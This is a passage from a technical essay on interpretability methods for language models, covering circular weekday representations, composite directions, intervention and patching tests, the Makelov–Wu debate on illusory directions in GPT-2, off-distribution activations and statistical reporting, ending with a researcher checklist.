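A more basic problem is that the shift vector can average out to zero. If the exposure is "one day later", the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps together lead back to the starting point, so their average is exactly zero. With a = 0, every composite has an indirect effect of zero, even if the model uses the circle every time it works out what day tomorrow is. Two composites at right angles would be enough to record the position on the circle.

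*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model computes with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle to compute with the concept.

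Gupta and colleagues tested whether points between the days on the circle represent anything. They moved the activation at the weekday token around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the effect on later layers and on the output. Both changed little near each day and rapidly halfway between two days. They then looked for inputs that would produce activations between the days. Changing the time of day moved the activations mostly in other directions. Moving the activation halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size along the direction for early and late hours shifted it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along its edge.

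Seven separate days are easier for a composite to handle than a continuous circle, because any two of them lie on a line. A researcher can make Monday the exposure's off value and Thursday its on value, then proceed as usual. Gradients would be a poor way to estimate b, however, because the later layers respond least to small changes where the real activations lie. The average gradient would therefore understate the effect of switching days. Changing the activation by half as much also doesn't produce a concept halfway between the two days. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is at only 22% of the circle's radius, closer to the centre than to any day.

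The same experiments support one part of the linear model. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 radii from their average. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. An excerpt's context therefore mostly adds the same vector to all seven days, as in the equation x = aA + u, and taking differences within matched pairs removes most of its effect.

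Concepts that really are continuous may behave differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for many such concepts, and reported that outputs change smoothly when the activations move along the curves for colour and temperature. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave a model sequences of words that traced a random walk on a grid. They fitted a curved surface to the activations, and moving along this surface let them control the grid's two dimensions separately. They also reported smooth changes for weekdays, but they steered close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes when they steered close to the output, but the output changed in steps when they intervened early in the model on the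 same prompts.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows how adding a vector can fail when representations lie on a curve. The model's predictions followed a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the aim was to raise the mean to 500. Adding a difference-of-means vector produced the right mean but made the predictions far too spread out, an error that would go undetected if the outcome measured only the mean. Moving along the fitted curve raised the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

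### Slopes that differ between prompts

A single composite can fail to capture a concept's full effect even when the concept has two values and a linear effect in each prompt, because the relevant direction may differ between prompts. Suppose that in half the prompts the concept shifts only the first coordinate and later layers read only that coordinate, so a = b = (1, 0), while in the other half a = b = (0, 1). The concept's effect through x is 1 in every prompt. Patching along the first coordinate has an effect of 1 in half the prompts and 0 in the rest, for an average of ½. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½ in every prompt. The average is ½ for every other direction in the plane too, so no single direction carries more than half of the average effect.

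Slopes can also cancel across prompts. If a word such as "not" reverses the effect of x, and half the prompts contain it, the average slope is zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention an example in which drinking alcohol raised the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger adults and lowered it in older ones.

The paper's data suggest that such variation is common. For 22 of the 26 heads in the name-completion circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. One of the three main copying heads had an average effect of 0.82, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.05. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, this head's effect has the opposite sign from its average in about one prompt in five. These prompts differed only in their names and templates. The figures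 mix differences in shift with differences in slope, so they don't show which of the two varies more.

Backpropagation gives a separate slope vector for each prompt, so a researcher can compare the slopes directly. If these vectors have equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of 0.1, the cosine between their average and a typical one is only √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and the average would poorly approximate the slope for any particular prompt.

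### What the remedies cost

Using several composites is the smallest departure from the linear method. For weekdays, each day can be its own exposure, with its own shift from a reference day. The six shifts span the plane of the circle, and any two independent composites in that plane are enough to identify the day. The pair that MaxIE returns for one exposure doesn't help, since both composites are built from the same d and b. Reducing x to a few composites also makes it practical to model curvature. Including all the squares and products of 4,096 coordinates adds about 8.4 million terms to a regression, but with two composites it adds only three. For the gate, the product of the two coordinates is the only extra term needed.

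The composites lose their individual meanings. Rotating the two composites for weekdays gives another pair that is just as good, so only the plane they span can be interpreted. If the regression includes products of the composites, the effect of one also depends on the value of the other.

**Local estimates** use a different direction for each group of prompts, such as those with and without "not". Each composite keeps its usual interpretation within its group, and opposite effects in different groups no longer cancel when averaged. But the researcher must know how to divide the prompts, and each group needs enough of them to estimate Σ. At the extreme, each prompt gets its own direction. Work on steering has moved this way. *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that no single vector can suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input, and lists several methods that adapt the vector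 to the prompt. However, a separate direction for each prompt only records what the model did without explaining it. A sensible compromise is to compute slopes for each prompt and check whether a few groups or principal components account for most of their variation.

**A kernel version of MaxIE** would replace the linear composite with a nonlinear function of x. The dual calculation uses the activations only through dot products between prompts, so another measure of similarity, called a kernel, can replace the dot product. Zihuai He suggests two standard kernels and notes that the bisector argument carries over unchanged, but doesn't carry out the extension. The result would be a score based on a new prompt's similarity to all the earlier ones. The score's gradient would change from point to point, so it would have no fixed reading direction. It would also have no writing direction.

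Overfitting would also be harder to control. If the activation vectors in a sample are all distinct, a kernel based on distance always allows some function that reproduces the exposure exactly. The effect then has no maximum unless the analyst restricts the functions allowed, as is also true of linear composites when coordinates outnumber prompts. The choice of kernel and penalty would therefore largely determine the size of the effect. Zihuai He also mentions replacing the linear equations with more flexible ones, but expects an exact solution to be hard to derive.

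**Learned nonlinear mediators** depart furthest from linearity. *MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026) assumes that thousands of measurements are noisy, nonlinear functions of a few hidden factors. One neural network compresses the background variables into a short code, and another does the same for the mediators. A third, smaller network is trained to predict the mediator code from the exposure and the background code, which pushes the codes towards the causal structure. The method trains the networks and estimates the natural direct and indirect effects from the codes on separate parts of the data.

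In simulations with 1,000 mediators, five hidden mediator factors and 300 observations, the nonlinear method had a typical error of 0.39, compared with 2.01 for a linear projection. With 3,000 observations, the errors were 0.29 for the nonlinear method and 0.37 for the linear projection, so the gain over linear methods is largest when data are scarce. In theory, the nonlinear method's error should have fallen from 0.29 at 1,200 observations to about 0.18 at 3,000, but it stayed at 0.29. Bo and colleagues also used data from 649 people to estimate how much of the effect of depressive symptoms on cognition passes through chemical marks on DNA. They estimated an indirect effect of 0.35, with an interval from −2.1 to 3.8, so even its sign is uncertain.

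MediEncoder is less suited to language models than to biology. It treats whatever the code leaves out as measurement noise, but a transformer's later layers take the full activations as input, including what the code discards. It also requires that nothing unmeasured confounds the mediators and the outcome, and that every value of the mediator factors can occur both with and without the exposure. The second condition nearly fails when a concept is easy to read from the activations.

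Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their learned representations may be hard to interpret. The theory requires only that the code can be converted back into the true factors, so any reversible and reasonably smooth distortion of a good code is equally acceptable. The ambiguity in the residual stream's coordinates is more limited, since it covers only rotations and similar linear changes.

Patching the whole vector x measures the nonlinear indirect effect through x for each pair of prompts without assuming a functional form, so none of these methods is needed just to measure that effect. The purpose of a composite is to give a simple description of *what* in x carries the effect, and the more flexible methods lose much of that simplicity.

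## Testing a candidate direction by intervention

MaxIE returns a direction with a positive indirect effect even from noise, so a large h(w) is weak evidence that the language model uses the direction. A researcher can test the direction by changing the composite during a run and comparing the result with the linear model's prediction and with the effect of patching the whole vector x.

### From a composite to a prediction

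Take a pair of prompts with activation vectors x₀ (without the concept) and x₁ (with it). To move the composite from its first value towards its second, the researcher adds this vector to x₀:

t(w·x₁ − w·x₀)r

Here t is the fraction of the distance to cover, and r is any vector for which w·r = 1. Averaged over pairs, the predicted change in the output is t(w·a)(b·r). It depends on r, so the researcher should choose r before the test. The last two columns give the predictions at t = 1 for two composites from the two-coordinate example:

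| Vector r | Predicted change | w = (1, 1) | w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σw/(w·Σw), the writing direction | h(w) | 1.5 | 1 |
| w/(w·w), as in one-direction patching | (w·a)(w·b)/(w·w) | 1.5 | 0 |
| a/(w·a), the concept's own shift | a·b | 1 | 1 |

Patching the whole of x in this example changes the output by 1.

When the prediction is wrong, the cause may be confounding if b comes from a regression, and is likely curvature if b comes from gradients.

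Testing several sizes helps to detect curvature. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that judge images and text, patches residual vectors at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in both directions between paired inputs. The gate from the previous section, Y = x₁x₂, shows why both precautions matter. These are the changes in output when the researcher patches along (1, 1):

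| Fraction t | Linear prediction | Concept inserted | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test at full size alone would find perfect agreement with the linear model.

Finally, the researcher can compare patching along the direction with patching the whole activation x. In the linear model, the effect of patching all of x is the sum of the effects of patching along the direction and patching everything else. If patching along the direction has a larger effect than patching all of x, the rest of x must have the opposite effect on the output. The researcher can check this by patching everything except the component along the direction. If the direction carries the whole effect, this patch should do nothing.

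### The GPT-2 experiments

In the three-unit network, patching along a misleading direction could imitate a real mediator. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task, in which the model should complete "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary".

Earlier work on this task found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that pass information to the last position about whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the signal. Their paired prompts differed only in the order of the names, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary".

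The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so the order has little total effect on the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". But if a patch changes only the order signal at the last position, the signal no longer matches the order of the names and the copying heads attend to the wrong name. The measure of success was the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference, which averaged about 3.5 without patching. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average, and a negative value means that the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

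They used distributed alignment search to train two directions at the last position, one in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8. The earlier work had found no significant role for that MLP layer. A third direction, also in the residual stream, was the average gradient of how much more the copying heads attend to one name's position than to the other's. The test prompts used new names, objects and places and a new sentence template.

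The MLP's hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything that follows. Makelov and colleagues split the trained direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a remainder, and patched along each. They made a similar split for the residual-stream directions. These are the reductions in the logit difference:

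| Direction | Whole direction | Disconnected part removed | Disconnected part only | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained | 46.7% | 13.5% | 0% | −8% |
| Residual stream, trained | 140.7% | 127.5% | 13.9% | 123.6% |
| Residual stream, gradient | 111.5% | 106.5% | 2.2% | 123.6% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half the logit difference, although patching the entire layer slightly increased it. As in the three-unit network, the disconnected part of the direction determined how far the patch moved the activations, and the rest changed the output. The disconnected part had this role because activations along it differ strongly between the two name orders. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest effect.

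Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream along the gradient direction. This contribution normally depends very little on the name order, but it depended strongly on the name order after the patch. The patch had therefore created a signal that the layer doesn't normally produce.

As a control, they repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They kept the real layer in place and added to its output only the change that patching caused in the random layer. The direction found in the random layer reduced the logit difference even more than the one found in the real layer. A random layer still passes on information about name order, and its output matrix can still write in any direction of the residual stream. A successful patch therefore needn't reflect anything the layer has learned.

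A comparable control for a composite is a concept that changes the activations but not the output. The formula for the maximum implies that MaxIE will usually find a composite with a positive effect even for such a concept.

### Why the residual stream may be safer

The residual-stream directions kept nearly all of their effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part. No residual-stream direction is strictly disconnected, because the later heads together read all 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a weaker definition, treating everything outside the 192 dimensions that the three copying heads use to determine where to attend as disconnected. Other components can still read this part, which may be why it had an effect of 13.9% on its own.

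Their main argument is that the residual stream is a bottleneck. The residual-stream vector at the last position contains everything that earlier layers have written there, so no earlier component can send the signal past the patch at that position. However, the signal can bypass an MLP layer through the residual connection around it.

Two further checks supported the trained residual direction. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The only components whose output along this direction differed between the two orders were the four heads already known to write the order signal.

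The bottleneck doesn't prevent the mixing that inflates a composite's effect, as in the example of French words. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%). If the model were linear and training had found the best possible direction, the angle between the concept's shift and the slope vector would be about 38 degrees. The same calculation gives about 95 degrees for the MLP layer, where all of the positive effect is excess.

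Adding dimensions increased the overshoot. A trained 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 190%. If the shift and slopes were the same for every prompt, 100 dimensions could do no better than the best single direction, so the increase suggests that they differ between prompts.

### The reply to the experiments

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the test for a misleading direction also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the input to the output. But part of this direction is disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it keeps only 20% of the effect.

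This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. One-direction patching uses a vector of length 1, and if the remainder is rescaled to that length, the third unit keeps its whole effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result. The test fails to identify the right direction with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the misleading sum of the first two units also keeps its whole effect. Without it, the sum keeps 40%, twice as much as the third unit.

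The same problem affects composites. For a linear model with a single output, every direction at right angles to the slope vector b is disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a multiple of b, and patching along b has an effect of a·b. For a composite, the removal test therefore only measures the joint effect again. The test was more informative for the MLP layer because that layer has 768 outputs.

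Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that nothing prevents earlier layers from using directions that don't affect later layers, so a real representation will usually have a disconnected part. They agree with Makelov and colleagues that the MLP result will be common, but they attribute it to the geometry of representations and don't consider it an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also object to the training and evaluation. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of test cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual direction. When they repeated the search, they got about 4% and 70%. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything, so anyone using this ordinary measure of success would already have rejected the MLP direction. A fall in the logit difference can also exaggerate a change in behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025,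 the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues defended the logit difference by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one component may matter without being able to change the answer by itself. This is a good reason to use logits when testing a composite, which may also carry only part of an effect. The number of changed answers is still worth reporting.

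Makelov and colleagues also trained directions in the MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 XL to change single facts, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, and the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

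The reply shows that a large disconnected part doesn't make an explanation false, and that the factual experiment provides little evidence about directions meant to generalise, but it doesn't explain away the name-completion result. Patching the MLP direction worked on new names and a new template, whereas patching the whole layer had the opposite effect, and a random layer gave a similar result. Makelov and colleagues therefore establish that a successful one-direction patch doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the direction.

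### Activations that no input produces

The MLP patch worked by producing activations that the layer doesn't normally have. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is hard to avoid. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin.

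They then prove that patching any subset of coordinates always stays within the natural set only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values can also occur naturally. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes have this property. Patching along a single direction always stays within the set only if any natural value along that direction can occur with any natural value of the rest of the activation. This is generally not true when activations are correlated.

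Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in Llama models. They tested adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

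Some departures are harmless. If the next matrix maps a change to zero, the change can't affect anything computed from that matrix's output. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusual size with the right sign doesn't matter either. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about what happens in the layers in between.

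For the harmful case, they constructed a small network with three hidden units and two classes, A and B. Adding the difference in means to the activations of class B changes every decision to A, so the intervention appears to work. For one of the two class B inputs, however, it works only by activating the third hidden unit, which no natural input activates. When they moved the altered vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors, which is the average of the two, the network no longer classified it as A.

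Other effects may appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A when a context value is 0.75 or lower, but a third class, C, when it is higher. Natural activations don't produce class C at values between 0.75 and 1. A test set without context values in that range would miss the problem.

Changing a composite can cause a similar mismatch, even along the composite's own writing direction. Suppose the best separator d is at right angles to b, and prompts with and without the concept are six standard deviations apart along d. Raising MaxIE's composite by as much as the concept does moves the score d·x only halfway from one group to the other. A probe would then place the altered vectors three standard deviations from both groups, where almost no natural activations lie.

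A general measure of distance can easily miss this mismatch. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched vector x is from the natural average μ with the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)), and by default flags values above 2. A typical natural vector with 768 coordinates has a distance of about 28, so the threshold should be set using held-out natural activations. In the example above, the mismatch would raise the distance from the average vector with the concept by only about 0.3, but checking the probe score separately would reveal it.

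The library also labels an unusual activation as harmful if patching it has a large effect, but a large effect could equally mean that the patch found something real. Repeating the intervention at a control position helps to distinguish the two. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at one token changed the confidence that a model reported, while interventions at the next token had much less effect, even though both moved the activations a similar distance from their original values. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the intervention could still have activated an unusual pathway specific to the first of the two tokens.

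Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training directions. For each patched vector, they average natural activations that have the intended concept values, then penalise the patched vector's distance from this average. With a small penalty, the search in a 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy and produced more natural activations. In a synthetic task, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to new classes.

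The penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes the same criticism and provides test cases with known harmful interventions, so that researchers can score methods for detecting them.

If natural activations lie on a curve, the intervention can follow it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also tests the reverse, optimising interventions to produce a chosen sequence of outputs and then measuring whether the resulting activations follow the curve.

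### Sampling error in intervention tests

The effect of even a well-designed intervention varies across prompts, and researchers often check the results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If a researcher keeps checking and stops when the interval looks favourable, the chance that it misses the true effect can be much higher than 5%.

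*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher first specifies a population of prompts, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. Each test draws a prompt and an intervention at random, and the intervals estimate the average score over both populations.

The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. After 2,000 tests, its interval extends 0.07 on either side of the average. A second version gives a much narrower interval when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that the value is wrong. If the value were right, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler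 does this.

On the same GPT-2 naming task, Asiaee tested whether restoring 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average. Confirming that it does took 1,875 pairs of prompts with the first method and 102 with the second.

Applying this to a composite requires a wider range of recovery scores. Asiaee sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, so effects of 123.6% and 140.7% would both count as 1, and the −8% for the MLP layer would count as 0. That would hide the overshoot that a test of a composite should look for. The method needs only a fixed range, so a researcher could use −1 to 3 and rescale it.

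The result also depends on which interventions are tested. In an image classifier, one simplified network agreed with the original in 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. A claim about a composite therefore needs to include the size of the intervention and the choice of r.

If a researcher tests 100 combinations of layer and position and reports the best, each interval should allow only a hundredth of the usual error rate. That correction doesn't cover the choice of w, which still requires new prompts. Asiaee also says that the method addresses estimation, not identification, so it can show that an effect is stable but not that the explanation of the effect is right.

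### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often treat a good test score as if it settled this second question. They list three assumptions that a causal claim based on activation patching needs: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant pathways, and the outcome measures the behaviour of interest. Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 has a large effect but violates the second assumption.

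They found no section devoted to such assumptions in the ten papers they examined. Five of the papers used a performance measure to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three did so in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section. Of those 30, either 19 or 26 substituted a performance measure for assumptions, depending on how disagreements between the coders were settled.

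The larger audit is weak evidence about the papers themselves, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the counts depend on the coding rules and aren't estimates for the whole field. Their case for disclosure doesn't rest on the counts, since a reader can't assess a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

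They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. The paper should then list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For a composite, the list should include the linear model, the source of b, the prompts used to estimate Σ and the vector r used to change the composite.

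### A checklist

1. Write down the assumptions, the vector r, the predicted change in output and the result that would count against the claim.
2. On new prompts, patch the whole of x in both directions. If this has almost no effect, treat a large effect along any single direction as suspect.
3. Change the composite by a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the distance, again in both directions, and compare the results with the prediction.
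4. Patch everything except the chosen direction. An effect of the opposite sign confirms an overshoot.
5. Repeat the whole search with a concept that changes the activations but not the output.
6. Compare the altered activations with natural ones that contain the concept, including their probe scores, and repeat the test in varied contexts.
7. Report intervals that allow for repeated checking and for the choice of layer and position, without cutting off effects above 100% or below zero.
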